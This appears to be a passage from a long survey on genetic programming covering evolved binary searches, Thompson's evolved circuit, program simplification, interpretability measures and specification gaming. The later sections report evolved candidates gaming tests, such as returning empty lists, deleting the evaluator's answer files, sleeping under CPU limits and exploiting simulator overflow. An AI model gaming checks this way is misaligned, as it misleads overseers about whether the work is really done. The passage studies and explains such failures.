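In one pair of subtrees, the 7-node subtree does `M0 := mid` if `KEY > Array[INDEX]` and otherwise does nothing. The 23-node subtree is the same, except that its `else` branch contains `INDEX := mid` inside three more copies of the test. The distance between `INDEX := mid` and doing nothing is 1. Each of the three surrounding `if`s halves it, because its other branch does nothing, so the distance between the `else` branches is 0.125. The `then` branches are identical, so their distance is 0, and averaging 0 with 0.125 gives a distance of 0.0625 between the subtrees.

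The true distance is 0 because the extra instruction can never run. The system computes 0.0625 because it doesn't track which conditions must already hold at each point in a program, but that is still small enough to flag the pair as similar.

Finally, the system groups subtrees from different solutions if every pair in the group is within a distance of 0.3, a threshold that Wolfson and colleagues chose by trial. A person then has to work out what the members of each group have in common. Each of the three groups in the paper contains subtrees from six or seven of the 35 solutions.

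One contained variations on a standard part of binary search, which moves M1 down when the key is smaller than the current element. Another contained whole search steps, including the 41-node fragment. The fragment becomes fairly easy to understand when read beside an equivalent 20-node version.

The remaining group was the most informative. Its members do nothing if the current element is the key, and otherwise move INDEX to the midpoint. Solutions that use this check have just set INDEX to M1, so the check preserves the right answer when the key is at the upper end of the interval. It would otherwise seem pointless, because a binary search is about to look at the midpoint anyway. The comparison had led Wolfson and colleagues to the same two-element problem that `INDEX := M1` solves.

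However, repetition is only a clue. Two members of this group came from code that never runs in their own programs. Crossover may have copied them from programs where they had an effect. The system can also miss matches. For example, it gives `M1 := INDEX` and `M1 := mid` the maximum distance of 1, even though they do the same thing immediately after `INDEX := mid`.

Some errors of this kind are unavoidable. Whether two expressions in a general-purpose programming language are equivalent is undecidable, meaning that no procedure can give the right answer for every pair. The evolved search programs always halt, so one could in principle compare two of them on every array of a given length with keys in a given range, but this wouldn't show whether they behave the same on arrays of other lengths. Wolfson and colleagues therefore settled for similarity in form as evidence of similarity in behaviour.

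The experiment was also a favourable test of the method. It had 35 independent solutions to compare, and the successful runs averaged about two days each. A harder problem might produce only one solution. The people interpreting the groups also knew how binary search works, which must have made its parts much easier to recognise.

### Surplus code and unfamiliar methods

The evolved searches are hard to read for two reasons. One is surplus code, such as the 27 extra nodes in the 41-node fragment, which a reader can remove without losing anything. The other is an unfamiliar method. For example, `INDEX := M1` is puzzling even in a program with no surplus code. That is only one line in a well-known algorithm, and a short trace explains it, but a program's whole method can also be unfamiliar.

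Adrian Thompson's tone detector is an example of this, although it is evolved hardware, not a program. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes how a genetic algorithm evolved strings of 1,800 bits to configure a 10 × 10 corner of cells on a reconfigurable chip. The bits set what each cell did and how it connected to its neighbours. The circuit had to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by outputting a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other.

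The circuit had no clock and no external components to measure time with. A signal passes through a cell in a few nanoseconds, while one cycle of the slower tone lasts a millisecond. Many people thought the task was impossible.

To score a circuit, Thompson played it five half-second bursts of each tone in random order and measured the difference between its average output voltages for the two tones. He had to calibrate the score so that circuits that passed the input straight to the output would get zero. Otherwise, small measurement effects raised their scores enough to trap the search. The experiment ran for 5,000 generations of 50 circuits each and took two to three weeks. The last visible faults disappeared around generation 4,100.

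Thompson then removed the surplus cells, much as Wolfson and colleagues did with their 50-node program. He looked for the largest set of cells that he could hold at constant values without affecting the output. That left 32 of the 100 cells, few enough to draw on a page, but the drawing did not show how the circuit worked. Some of the 32 had no connected path to the output, yet the circuit performed worse when he held them constant, and much worse for one of them. Thompson suggested that these cells influenced their neighbours through the power supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling, neither of which appeared in the drawing.

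Human designers avoid this situation by dividing a circuit into parts and restricting how the parts interact, so that they can understand each part separately. Thompson deliberately imposed no such restrictions, so the search could use any physical property of the chip that improved the score, including those a digital designer would try to suppress.

This made the circuit sensitive to its surroundings. Thompson heated the chip with a 60-watt light bulb and cooled it by opening the laboratory windows on a chilly evening. The circuit worked perfectly across the 10°C range it was exposed to during evolution, but outside that range its output became unsteady. When he moved the final population to another part of the same chip, the fitness of its best circuit fell by about 7%. A different member of the population came within 0.1% of perfect fitness there, and another 100 generations restored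 perfect performance.

*Analysis of Unconventional Evolved Electronics*, a later article, discussed whether anyone needs to understand bizarre circuits that work. Measurements showed that the circuit is inactive while an input pulse is high, yet within 200 nanoseconds of the pulse ending, its output correctly reflects how long the pulse lasted. Neither a digital simulation nor a copy built from separate chips ever reproduced this behavior, and parts of the mechanism remained unknown.

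A patient reader can always work out what evolved programs like the searches above will do with a particular input, because their language defines every instruction. This isn't possible with Thompson's diagram, which leaves out part of the mechanism.

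## Simplifying evolved programs and measuring readability

Wolfson and colleagues shortened their evolved searches by hand, but software can do much of this work. The available methods differ mainly in how they decide that a piece of code is surplus. Suppose a search for `x*x + x`, using the inputs 0, 1 and 2 as fitness cases, returns this 11-node program:

`max(x*x, x) + (x + (x-x))`

The function `max` returns the larger of its two arguments. The program's outputs are 0, 2 and 6, so its error is zero.

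### Rewriting, replacing and deleting

Algebraic rewriting applies a fixed list of rules. One rule turns `x-x` into 0 and another turns `x+0` into `x`. Together they reduce the program to `max(x*x, x) + x`, which has 7 nodes. These rules hold for every input, so the program behaves as it did before. Rewriting stops there because `max(x*x, x)` isn't always equal to `x*x`.

Someone has to write the simplification rules, and Javed and colleagues point out that the order in which the software applies them can change the result. The rules must also match how the programming language defines its operations. In school algebra `(a*x)/x` equals `a`, but under protected division it equals 1 when `x` is 0.

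A second method is to run the program on the fitness cases and record the outputs of every branch.

| Branch | Nodes | Outputs at x = 0, 1, 2 |
|---|---|---|
| `max(x*x, x)` | 5 | 0, 1, 4 |
| `x*x` | 3 | 0, 1, 4 |
| `x+(x-x)` | 5 | 0, 1, 2 |
| `x-x` | 3 | 0, 0, 0 |
| `x` | 1 | 0, 1, 2 |

It then replaces each branch with the shortest one with the same outputs. `max(x*x, x)` becomes `x*x` and `x+(x-x)` becomes `x`, so the program shrinks to `x*x + x`, which has 5 nodes.

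In *Inexact Simplification of Symbolic Regression Expressions with Locality-sensitive Hashing*, Aldeia, de França and La Cava (2024) keep one table of branches for the whole search, so a short branch from one program can replace a long one in another. Comparing every pair of branches would be slow, so their system converts each branch's outputs into a 256-bit key that similar outputs tend to share, and compares only branches with the same key. In a single run it stored 7,324 expressions under 5,144 keys. It also simplified `log(exp(x))` to `x` without a hand-written rule.

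The third method deletes a random part of the program, runs the program again and keeps the change if the results are the same. *Effective Simplification of Evolved Push Programs Using a Simple, Stochastic Hill-climber* (Spector and Helmuth, 2014) applies it to programs in Push, a language designed for genetic programming in which instructions can appear in any order and still run. For programs represented as trees, the equivalent is to replace a function with one of its own branches.

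On the 11-node program, this method might first replace `x+(x-x)` with `x`. The outputs stay the same, so it keeps the change. Next it might replace `max(x*x, x)` with `x`, but the output at x = 2 falls from 6 to 4, so it undoes the change. Replacing the same branch with `x*x` keeps the outputs the same, and the program is again `x*x + x`. Any further deletion changes an output.

*DiSciPLE* (2025) combines two simplification methods. It evolves programs that compute a list of features, which a linear regression then weights to make a prediction. It first removes code whose result never reaches the return statement, since that code can't affect the output. Then it drops every feature whose weight is below about 5% of the largest, along with the code that only those features needed. This second step is an approximation, and a small weight reliably indicates a small contribution only if the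 features have similar ranges.

### Same on the fitness cases, different elsewhere

At x = 0.5 the original 11-node program returns 1, but `x*x + x` returns 0.75. The two programs differ for every x between 0 and 1, where there are no fitness cases. The user in this example wanted `x*x + x`, so the simplification repaired a fault. A user who wanted `max(x*x, x) + x` would have supplied the same three fitness cases, and the simplification would have broken a correct program.

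This also happens with real data, such as a yacht dataset on which Aldeia and colleagues' system learned to replace `max(x5*x5, x0)` with `x5*x5` because the square was always larger in the training data. The researchers count such rules as an advantage, since algebra could never produce them, but acknowledge that some replacements are exact only on the training data.

In *Improving Generalization of Evolved Programs through Automatic Simplification* (2017), Helmuth, McPhee and colleagues measured how often deletion helps or does harm. They took about 900 evolved Push programs that passed all their training cases on 24 introductory programming problems, simplified each one 500 times using five variants of the method, and ran every result on held-out tests. Most programs shrank to half their size or less.

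| Original program | Simplified version passes held-out tests | Simplified version fails |
|---|---|---|
| Passed held-out tests | 289,265 | 3,735 |
| Failed held-out tests | 53,787 | 102,617 |

Simplification fixed about a third of the failing cases and broke just over 1% of the passing ones, raising the share that passed from 65% to 76%. A likely reason is that some of the deleted code handled only particular training cases.

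Some cases are much worse than the average. For one program that solved the Double Letters problem, only 37 of 100 simplifications by one variant still passed the held-out tests. Anyone who simplifies a program this way should therefore test the short version again. They should also run the version they have read, because the original and the simplified copy may behave differently on untested inputs.

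Javed and colleagues distinguish simplifying programs after a run from simplifying them during it. Simplifying during a run affects the search, takes more computing time and can reduce the variety in the population, so many systems do it only every few generations or only to some programs.

Aldeia and colleagues simplified every new program during the run and compared the results with those of ordinary runs, repeating the test 30 times on each of six datasets. The final formulas were no shorter, but they used fewer hard-to-interpret functions, such as logarithms, or nested them less deeply. Their median error was also about 20% lower. Aldeia and colleagues think that removing surplus code made room under the size limit, which the search then filled with useful code.

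### The effective program inside a tree

The effective program is the part of a tree that determines its output. *On The Nature Of The Phenotype In Tree Genetic Programming*, by Wolfgang Banzhaf and Illya Bakurov, calls this part the phenotype and measures its size. Their method replaces branches that behave alike, starting with the largest, but takes replacements only from the same tree. The shortened trees never go back into the population, so the simplification does not affect the search.

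The experiments ran GP on five real datasets, including house prices and concrete strength, with populations of 100 for 100 generations and no depth limit. On average, the effective programs were two to three times smaller than the full trees, and they grew much more slowly during the run.

Banzhaf and Bakurov call this extraction exact, but it treats two branches as equal if their outputs on the training data match to five decimal places. It could therefore make the same kind of mistake as the replacement of `max(x*x, x)`. In these runs, the best programs and their effective versions had practically the same errors, with small rounding differences in about 1% of cases.

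An approximate version measures the distance between the outputs of every pair of branches in a tree and treats the closest pairs as interchangeable. Banzhaf and Bakurov tried this with the closest 2.5%, 5%, 10% and 20% of pairs. The resulting programs were 10 to 20 times smaller than the originals.

That reduction is less useful because approximation made the best programs worse, and those are the ones a user would want to read, even though it lowered the population's average error. In one example, the exact method removed a branch that the program multiplied by zero, and the 2.5% threshold produced the same result. The higher thresholds reduced the whole program to a single node, which Banzhaf and Bakurov consider of little use. The relative threshold may be part of the problem, since some pairs of branches are always the closest in their tree, even if their outputs are quite different.

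### Opaque algorithms and readable formulas

People who evolve algorithms and people who evolve formulas describe GP in almost opposite terms. Spector and Helmuth write that oversized programs burden the people who have to interpret and maintain them. Banzhaf and Bakurov recommend GP as a transparent alternative to neural networks, because an evolved formula shows explicitly how its inputs lead to a prediction. Javed and colleagues call GP inherently "white-box", but also say that unwanted code can make its programs hard to understand.

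The evolved binary searches support the first view, because they were hard to read even for people who knew the algorithm. Push programs can be stranger. Helmuth and colleagues report that they quite often use the number of instructions waiting to run as a numerical constant, without ever running those instructions. A reader would try to work out what the instructions compute, even though only their number matters.

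Evolved formulas can be much easier to read. The smallest formula Aldeia and colleagues found for the yacht data with simplification has 9 nodes and a test error of 1.98. The smallest from GP without simplification has 15 nodes and an error of 2.08. Anyone comfortable with algebra can read a formula that short.

Claims that a formula is interpretable are often based only on its length. *Interpretable Non-linear Survival Analysis with Evolutionary Symbolic Regression* (2025) describes its formulas as reasonably small and says they "stand a chance of being interpretable", but doesn't try to interpret them. *Current Challenges of Symbolic Regression* lists needlessly complex models among the field's long-standing problems.

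Part of the disagreement comes from size. Researchers who want readable formulas often limit their size, sometimes to as few as 25 nodes, while the perfect binary searches averaged 116. Size doesn't explain all of it, though, because `INDEX := M1` was puzzling even in the hand-simplified search of 14 nodes.

The loop made that line hard to understand. A formula has no loop and stores nothing between steps, so each branch always gives the same output for the same inputs, and a reader can plot and understand it separately. In the search program, the reader has to follow the stored values from one pass to the next.

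An evolved formula is also easier to interpret when readers know the subject and what the variables stand for than when they see only names like `x3` and `x7`. *Thinking Outside the Template with Modular GP-GOMEA* (2025) examines part of an evolved formula for daily bicycle rentals by checking how that part responds to its inputs. The researchers could treat it as a feature that rises and falls with the number of rentals, but they found it harder to say how it fitted into the whole formula.

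So the two groups are mostly describing different programs, and they also use different standards. A program is "white-box" if a reader can inspect every operation in it, even if the reader doesn't understand it. The evolved searches are also white-box in this sense.

### Measuring readability

The usual measure of readability is still the number of nodes in a program. *GESR* (2026), which presents a new GP method for finding formulas, compares methods on problems that all of them fit almost perfectly. It runs each method 20 times per problem and uses the average node count to judge how interpretable the results are. Counting nodes is easy and needs no human readers, but it gives `x+x` and `sin(sin(x))` the same score because each has three nodes.

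Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues generated 1,000 random formulas for *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) and asked people about them in an online survey. The 334 people who completed it each answered eight multiple-choice questions, for a total of 2,672 answers.

Half the questions asked people to work out a formula's output or recognise its graph. For example, one gave `(5*x1 + 1)/cos(x2 - 3.14)` with x1 = 8 and x2 = 6.28 and asked which of four values was closest to the result. The correct answer was −41. The other half asked how a formula behaves as one variable changes, such as whether it is always defined or ever becomes negative. People also rated their confidence in each answer.

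Virgolin and colleagues grouped the answers by four properties of the formulas and dropped groups with fewer than ten answers, which left 73 data points. The score for each point was the share of correct answers multiplied by average confidence. They then fitted a linear formula to these scores, on a percentage scale:

score = 79.1 − 0.2 × nodes − 0.5 × operations − 3.4 × non-arithmetic operations − 4.5 × longest chain of non-arithmetic operations

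Non-arithmetic operations include sine and cosine, and a chain is one such operation directly inside another. This formula gives `x*x + x` a score of 77.1. The 19-node program from the first section, `x*x*x - x*x - x*x + x + x + x`, scores 70.8, although it is almost four times as long. `sin(cos(sin(x)))` has only 4 nodes and scores below 60. Adding `+ x` to a program lowers its score by 0.9 points, while adding another sine to a chain lowers it by 8.6.

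The formula is a rough guide. It explained about half the variation in scores not used to fit it (R² = 0.545), with an average error of 26%. Because it was derived from random formulas with no meaning, it can't account for what a reader knows about the subject.

Virgolin and colleagues then used the score as a second goal in GP, alongside accuracy, and compared this with minimising size. They ran both versions 50 times on each of 13 datasets. Among the most accurate formulas from each run, those evolved with the learned score had significantly lower test error on nine datasets. These formulas were usually longer but contained fewer non-arithmetic operations. Virgolin and colleagues judged them easier or about as easy to interpret, based on their own reading of examples, but did not test this on other people.

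In a later experiment, Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues (2021) let 61 engineering students steer the search (*Model Learning with Personalized Interpretability Estimation (ML-PIE)*). During a run of about ten minutes, each student repeatedly saw two evolved formulas and clicked on the one that seemed more interpretable. A small neural network learned from these clicks to estimate the interpretability of the other formulas in the population. To save effort, the system showed students the formulas whose estimates were most uncertain.

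After 94 runs on house prices and credit approval, Virgolin and colleagues had each student's network rank about 9,000 formulas. They compared the rankings on a scale where 0 means identical order and 1 is the value expected for a random order. Pairs of students' rankings differed by 0.13 on average, though some pairs differed much more. The students' rankings differed from the 2020 formula's by about 0.20 and from a ranking by size by about 0.25.

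These figures compare trained networks, not the students' own answers. Every network was first trained on estimates from the 2020 formula, which probably made the rankings more alike. The screen also showed each formula's size beside it, which may have encouraged students to choose the shorter one. Even so, size was the measure that agreed least with their rankings.

At the end of each run, the students compared formulas from their own run with equally accurate ones from runs that had used size or the 2020 formula as the measure. The choice of measure hardly mattered for simple formulas. For more complex house-price formulas, students favoured those from their own run over those from runs that minimised size by about 20%. For credit approval, they favoured the formulas from size-minimising runs by about 7%, probably because the formulas were mostly sums and differences and varied mainly in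 length. Virgolin and colleagues call the overall preference for personalised formulas marginal. They had not told the students what the variables meant, and suggest that experts who knew the subject might show a stronger preference.

Node count also doesn't account for repetition. *Thinking Outside the Template with Modular GP-GOMEA* evolves formulas that can use the same part in several places, and a reader needs to understand that part only once. A formula with the same number of nodes would take much longer to understand if the second copy looked different but did nearly the same thing.

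*How Simple Can It Get?* (2026) starts with short equations for financial decisions and reduces them in stages, first to rules that give only the direction of an effect and then to simple tallies. The 36 people surveyed found the simpler forms easier, but the form they preferred in practice depended on their profession. The study measured stated preferences and did not test whether the simpler forms led to better decisions.

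*Evolving Explanations* (2026) argues that even fairly small formulas can be hard to understand for experts in other fields who lack a strong mathematical background. It uses a language model to explain a formula in words, then translates the explanation back into a formula and compares the two formulas. This can catch a fluent explanation that describes the wrong formula, such as one that misses how two variables interact. A correct explanation may still be hard to follow, and only a test with readers can measure that.

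## How a program scores well without solving the problem

Readability matters most when a program's score is misleading. The 19-node program from the small run had an error of zero but computed the wrong formula. Researchers have found much odder exploits, including a sorting program that returned no numbers and a program that deleted the file of correct answers.

Many of the best-known cases come from Lehman and colleagues, who asked people working on digital evolution for stories about surprising results. They received 90 submissions and published 32 first-hand anecdotes, which they call a "greatest hits" collection. The collection shows how varied exploits are, but not how often they happen, because the anecdotes were selected and nobody counted the runs in which nothing odd occurred. Lehman and colleagues believe that a mismatch between the fitness function and the intended goal is probably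 the most common way evolution surprises researchers, but this is an impression. Evidence about rates has to come from audits of evolved patches, such as the one by Smith, Barr and colleagues.

The collection also covers much more than GP. Of the main cases below, the ones about sorting, deleted files, sleeping programs and aircraft brakes involve GP. Others involve neural networks, simulated bodies or lists of numbers. They are relevant because in nearly all of them, candidates survived based on an automatic score.

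### Tests that check too little

MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a US defence research centre, tried the repair system GenProg on a sorting program that sometimes failed to sort. The tests checked whether the output was in order. GenProg produced a version that always returned an empty list, which passed because an empty list has no two numbers in the wrong order.

Weimer tells the same story in *Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms* (2013) and adds that more tests led to a better repair. He also contributed to the later collection, so the two accounts aren't independent.

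For the input [3, 1, 2], the right answer is [1, 2, 3]. The table shows the results of three possible tests on that answer and on three wrong ones.

| Output | Order only | Order and length | Order and same elements |
|---|---|---|---|
| [1, 3, 2] | fails | fails | fails |
| [] | passes | fails | fails |
| [0, 0, 0] | passes | passes | fails |
| [1, 2, 3] | passes | passes | passes |

The output [1, 3, 2] is one swap away from the answer, yet it is the only wrong output that fails all three tests. Checking the length rules out the empty list, but a program that returns three zeros still passes.

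A fitness function for sorting might test a program on a list containing 1, 2 and 3. There are 1,111 lists of up to three single digits that the program could return. Checking that the output is in order accepts 286 of them, and also checking its length reduces that to 220. Requiring the same elements as the input leaves only the right answer. This last check must count repeats, or it would accept [1, 3] as the sorted version of [3, 1, 3]. The fitness function also needs more than one input, since a program that always returns [1, 2, 3] would pass on this one.

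A weak test can also rank a useless program above a nearly correct one. Suppose there are ten non-empty inputs and the buggy program sorts seven of them, leaving the other three out of order. Under the order test, the buggy program scores 7 and the empty-list program scores 10. Under the strictest test, they score 7 and 0.

GenProg had exploited a similar gap in the tests for one of the first programs its developers tried, a web server called nullhttpd. The server had a security hole in its handling of POST requests, which browsers use to send data. Five tests checked the server's normal work, such as fetching a page, but none checked that POST still worked. GenProg closed the hole by removing POST altogether. After the developers added a sixth test, GenProg produced a good repair.

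Removing a feature is sometimes acceptable. In *The Evolution of Automated Software Repair*, Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) recall a GenProg patch that closed a security hole in PHP, a language for writing web pages, but disabled replacements of a single character. They tested it on 12,000 past PHP requests, and the share of responses that changed was not statistically different from zero. Someone who urgently needed to close the hole might be happy with that patch. Whether it counts as exploiting the fitness function depends on the intended goal, which the tests only partly specify.

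Adding a test can also replace one loophole with another. Peter Krcah bred simulated creatures, made of blocks, to jump, and scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Most runs produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm, but a few produced tall towers that didn't move. He then scored the height reached by the block that started lowest, since a motionless tower could not raise that block.

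Some of the new creatures were extremely tall, with a heavy head on a long, thin pole, and appeared to jump almost ten times as high. Watching them showed that each one kicked its foot off the ground and toppled head first. The foot swung upwards as the head fell, so the creature scored well without jumping.

### Candidates that interfere with the evaluator

In another GenProg experiment, the evaluator compared each candidate's output with the ideal output stored in text files. After several generations, many candidates suddenly had perfect scores. The researchers read the programs and found them still broken. One candidate had deleted the files containing the ideal output when it ran, and the evaluator counted missing files as a perfect match.

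The deletion gave every candidate a perfect score, including those that had done nothing unusual. After that, selection could no longer favor good programs over bad ones, and the scores could not be used to identify the program that had made the deletion.

Weimer places this case in GenProg's work on binary and assembly code, the low-level instructions that a processor runs. In *Automated Program Repair through the Evolution of Assembly Code*, Schulte, Forrest and Weimer (2010) describe such a search. It deletes, copies, swaps and recombines instructions without safety checks, so a candidate can end up running arbitrary code. They evaluated candidates inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer, to protect the real one, but a candidate can still reach any target files inside the virtual machine.

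Weimer lists other candidates that affected the systems around them. Some killed the command shell that started them. Others used up memory until the operating system began shutting down processes, sometimes including GenProg. One group sent developers so much email that Amazon, whose computers were running the experiment, warned the team about spam. He doesn't indicate that any of this improved a score, so these are accidents rather than exploits, but they show how much a candidate could affect outside its own code.

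The evolved binary searches could not have done any of these things, because their language only let them compare numbers and set three variables. The building blocks a designer allows therefore limit which exploits are possible.

A candidate can score well without changing the evaluator if the evaluator misreads its result. When GenProg worked on PHP, its code and PHP's test system interpreted the number that reports how a program ended differently. As a result, a candidate that always crashed counted as passing, and GenProg offered it as a repair.

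A program can also score well by crashing its opponents. In a student competition at the University of Texas in 1997, programs played five-in-a-row noughts and crosses on an unlimited board. One entry was an evolved neural network that could play on squares extremely far away. It won many games because its opponents enlarged their stored copy of the board to include the distant square, ran out of memory and forfeited.

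### Limits measured by a stand-in

Randomly altered programs often loop forever, so an evaluator needs a way to stop them. One GenProg project limited CPU time, the time a processor spends working on a program. The search produced programs that slept forever, which stayed under the limit because the operating system pauses a sleeping program, so it uses almost no CPU time.

The designers wanted to avoid waiting for programs that would never finish. CPU time approximates waiting time only while a program is busy, because a sleeping program uses almost none. A limit on elapsed time would have stopped both busy and sleeping programs. Schulte and colleagues used an eight-second timeout when building and testing their candidates, partly because even the standard tools for processing assembly code often stalled on mutated files.

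This case is less complete than the sorting one. Neither Lehman and colleagues nor Weimer gives the sleeping programs' scores. The programs evaded the limit, but they may not have passed any other test.

### Patterns in the data

Kai Olav Ellefsen, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune evolved neural networks that were supposed to learn which objects were safe to eat. They changed which objects were poisonous from one generation to the next, so a network could not inherit the answer and had to learn it from rewards and punishments during its lifetime.

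Some of the best networks had almost no connections and ignored most of their inputs, including the ones needed to recognise the objects. They could do well without those inputs because food and poison always alternated, so a network could simply eat after a poisonous item and refuse after a safe one. Once the network knows where it is in the sequence, that rule is right every time, but on a random sequence with equal numbers of each it is right only half the time. The researchers fixed the problem by randomising the order.

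Charles Ofria studied populations of small programs that copy themselves. These populations have no fitness function in the usual sense, because programs that copy themselves faster leave more copies. Ofria wanted to stop them from getting faster so that he could study something else. He measured each new mutant in an isolated test and removed it if it copied itself faster than its parent. Randomising the test was not enough to stop the programs from getting faster.

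Copying rates stayed level for a while and then rose anyway. The isolated test always used the same inputs, and the surviving programs had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those inputs. Ofria switched to random inputs, drawn the same way as in the main population. Rates still rose, though less, because programs now only sometimes performed the tasks that sped them up. A program that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test. Ofria solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each line of descent during the run and removing any program that copied itself faster than its ancestors had.

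### Faults in the simulator

In 1997 Robert Feldt used GP to evolve a controller for a system that stops aircraft on a runway. The aircraft catches a cable attached to two drums, and the controller sets the braking pressure every 10 metres. According to *Generating diverse software versions with genetic programming* (Feldt, 1998), the controller must stop the aircraft within 335 metres without putting too much force on the cable, the pilot or the aircraft's structure. Each failure adds a penalty, so a perfect program scores zero.

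Feldt expected the search to take many generations, according to Lehman and colleagues, but nearly perfect programs appeared almost immediately, even for heavy bombers. He could find no bug in the GP system and began to suspect the simulator. The evolved programs were producing a force that would have seriously endangered a real aircraft. The force was so large that the calculation overflowed, meaning the computer could not store the number, and the simulator sometimes recorded it as zero. Three of the four penalties in Feldt's fitness function are for excessive force, so a recorded force of zero avoids all three.

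The results he published after fixing the fault look much more like those of a hard problem. He ran the search 80 times and tested the best program from each run on 10,000 combinations of mass and speed. Even the best of these programs failed 392 of the combinations, and the average was about 1,300 failures.

Feldt wanted to evolve several different programs for the same job and have them vote, so that one program's mistake would not matter. He warned that the evaluation environment had to be free of errors because it was a "single point of failure" for all of them. If three programs exploited the same fault in a simulator, for example, they would outvote a sound one.

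Physics simulators often contain shortcuts, some of which are safe only for the cases their designers had in mind. Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots in a simulator that chose its time step from the number of cells in the robot's body. It saved computing time by using longer steps for smaller bodies, which usually needed less precision. The search produced robots with only a few cells. During the long steps, their lowest cells sank into the ground before the simulator detected a collision and pushed them out with a strong upward force. This free energy made the robots vibrate and slide quickly across the ground. To prevent this, the team raised the minimum body size, changed the time steps and increased the damping on contact with the ground.

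### Constraints that nobody wrote down

Christian Gagné and colleagues evolved a system of lenses using evolution strategies, a method that works on lists of numbers rather than programs. An earlier study with a different optimisation method had identified two families of designs as probably the best possible. The evolved design beat them by a factor of two and met every formal requirement, but nobody had thought to specify a maximum thickness, and one lens was more than 20 metres thick.

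The design was useless because the designers had assumptions about a lens's size that they never stated, not because the measurement was faulty. It would have been useless even if the optical score was exactly right.

In one case from geophysics, researchers used an evolutionary algorithm to infer the layers of rock underground from the echoes of explosions. The layouts it produced scored very well on a standard measure of how the waves align. But a specialist said that nobody with even a little experience of seismic data could accept them, because they showed chaotic piles of many-sided rocks. The measure had worked for geologists because they would never have proposed such layouts.

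### Why the search often finds the exploit first

Lehman and colleagues observe that an exploit is often functionally simpler than the behaviour the researcher wanted. Returning an empty list takes one instruction, while sorting takes a loop, comparisons and swaps. Falling over takes less coordination than jumping. The food-and-poison networks needed to store only one result instead of a list of objects.

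Exploits may also far outnumber solutions. On the input [3, 1, 2], the order test accepts 285 wrong lists of up to three digits and one correct list. Le Goues and colleagues note that some program can always satisfy a partial specification without satisfying the full one. With a weak test, such programs can be so common that a random change is more likely to produce one than a correct program.

When the search starts from existing code, the number of changes needed to reach a passing program also matters. Schulte and colleagues were surprised by how few changes most of their repairs needed. In their main comparison, 238 runs on seven programs ended in a successful assembly-code repair. Of these repairs, 78 came from deleting an instruction, 99 from swapping two and 61 from inserting a copy of one. The successful runs needed about 25 evaluations on average, fewer than the 40 candidates in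 one generation. Le Goues and colleagues likewise say that GenProg's repairs are usually edits of one or two lines.

Many of those repairs may have been good, and Schulte and colleagues left a careful study of their quality for later. But a search that makes small edits will quickly find an exploit that needs only a small edit. Suppose each possible edit has a 1 in 1,000 chance of occurring in a new candidate. An exploit that needs one edit then takes about 1,000 candidates to find. A proper fix that needs two specific edits together takes about a million, unless the first edit already improves the score. Since the search stops when a candidate passes every test, it will probably stop at the exploit and never reach the fix.

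If the run continues after a program finds an exploit, selection spreads it. Suppose one program out of 1,000 has the best score and the system uses tournaments of seven, the size Langdon and Banzhaf chose. If every child were an exact copy of its parent, there would be about 7 copies of that program after one generation, 48 after two, 290 after three and 910 after four. By the fifth generation, they would fill the population. Crossover and mutation damage some copies, so an actual takeover is slower, but it can still eliminate programs that were partway to solving the problem. Feldt notes that a population can converge before it has found a good solution.

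Lehman and colleagues relate these cases to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes unreliable when people are under pressure to optimise it. In the sorting test, ordered output is quite good evidence that a human-written program works, because no programmer would repair a sort by making it return nothing. It is much weaker evidence for the programs in GenProg's search that no programmer would write. Selection favours whichever programs score highest, for whatever reason, without the intent to cheat that a person gaming a sales target might have.

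### Exploits as bug reports

Exploits can be useful because they expose faults in software, and Lehman and colleagues describe several as unintended debugging. In one case, a team at the University of Freiburg tested evolution strategies on the Atari game Q*bert. The search found a sequence of moves that finished the first level without starting the next, which let the player keep collecting points. This raised the best score from around 24,000 to nearly a million. The game's original developers, who had worked on a different version, had not known about the bug.

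Other exploits expose a missing requirement. A 20-metre-thick lens, for example, makes it obvious that the specification needs a limit on thickness. Feldt (1999), in *Genetic Programming as an Explorative Tool in Early Software Development Phases*, proposed using GP deliberately in this way, before anyone writes the real software. He analysed data from a pilot experiment to see which inputs were difficult and what effect each requirement had, then used the results to question and prioritise the requirements.

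Lehman and colleagues also report that all the GenProg problems were fixable, and that changing the fitness function or forbidding certain behaviour eventually led to properly repaired programs. Many of their other cases were also fixable, though some took several attempts, as Krcah's second scoring rule and Ofria's three versions of his test show.

William Punch and a group of physicists searched for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, using the physicists' well-tested model of the forces between atoms as the fitness function. The search placed all the atoms at the same point. The physicists changed the model to rule this out, but the next run found arrangements that scored very well and broke a different physical law. The physicists then ended the collaboration with the problem unresolved.

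These stories are also poor evidence of how well people find exploits, because they include only the ones somebody noticed. Most of those were conspicuous, such as perfect scores that appeared overnight, a creature that jumped ten times too high, or a lens as thick as a building. An exploit that slightly improved the score of a large program nobody could follow would be inconspicuous, as were the evolved binary searches that missed a single key.

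Feldt wrote that people cannot debug GP programs in the ordinary way. He suggested evolving a faulty program further, or running the search again with more emphasis on the requirement it had failed. Either remedy can work once someone knows what is wrong, but both use the evaluator that accepted the faulty program.

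## Evolved bug fixes that pass the tests but are wrong

GenProg offers better evidence of how often evolved programs exploit their tests than the anecdotes do. Its developers ran it on 105 defects in real software and published the patches, so other researchers could check them.

### How GenProg searches for a fix

GenProg starts with a buggy C program and a suite of tests. Most of the tests already pass and represent behaviour the program should keep, while at least one fails because of the bug. *GenProg*, by Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues, describes an early version whose fitness function gives a candidate 1 point for passing each test that the original program passed and 10 points for passing each test that it failed. *A Systematic Study of Automated Program Repair*, by Le Goues, Dewey-Vogt and colleagues, reports 2012 tests of a later version that gives the originally failing tests only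 double weight.

A large program allows too many changes for a blind search, so GenProg restricts its edits. It changes whole statements, such as an assignment or a function call, and never part of an expression. Any code it adds must come from elsewhere in the same program, because a programmer who forgot a check in one place has often written it in another. This worked for the web server nullhttpd. Once the tests covered POST requests, GenProg found a five-line repair that sent those requests through another function, which already checked their length.

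GenProg also concentrates on statements that run during a failing test, especially those that no passing test reaches. The statements that only failing tests reach are the most likely to contain the bug, but GenProg can also delete them without making any passing test fail.

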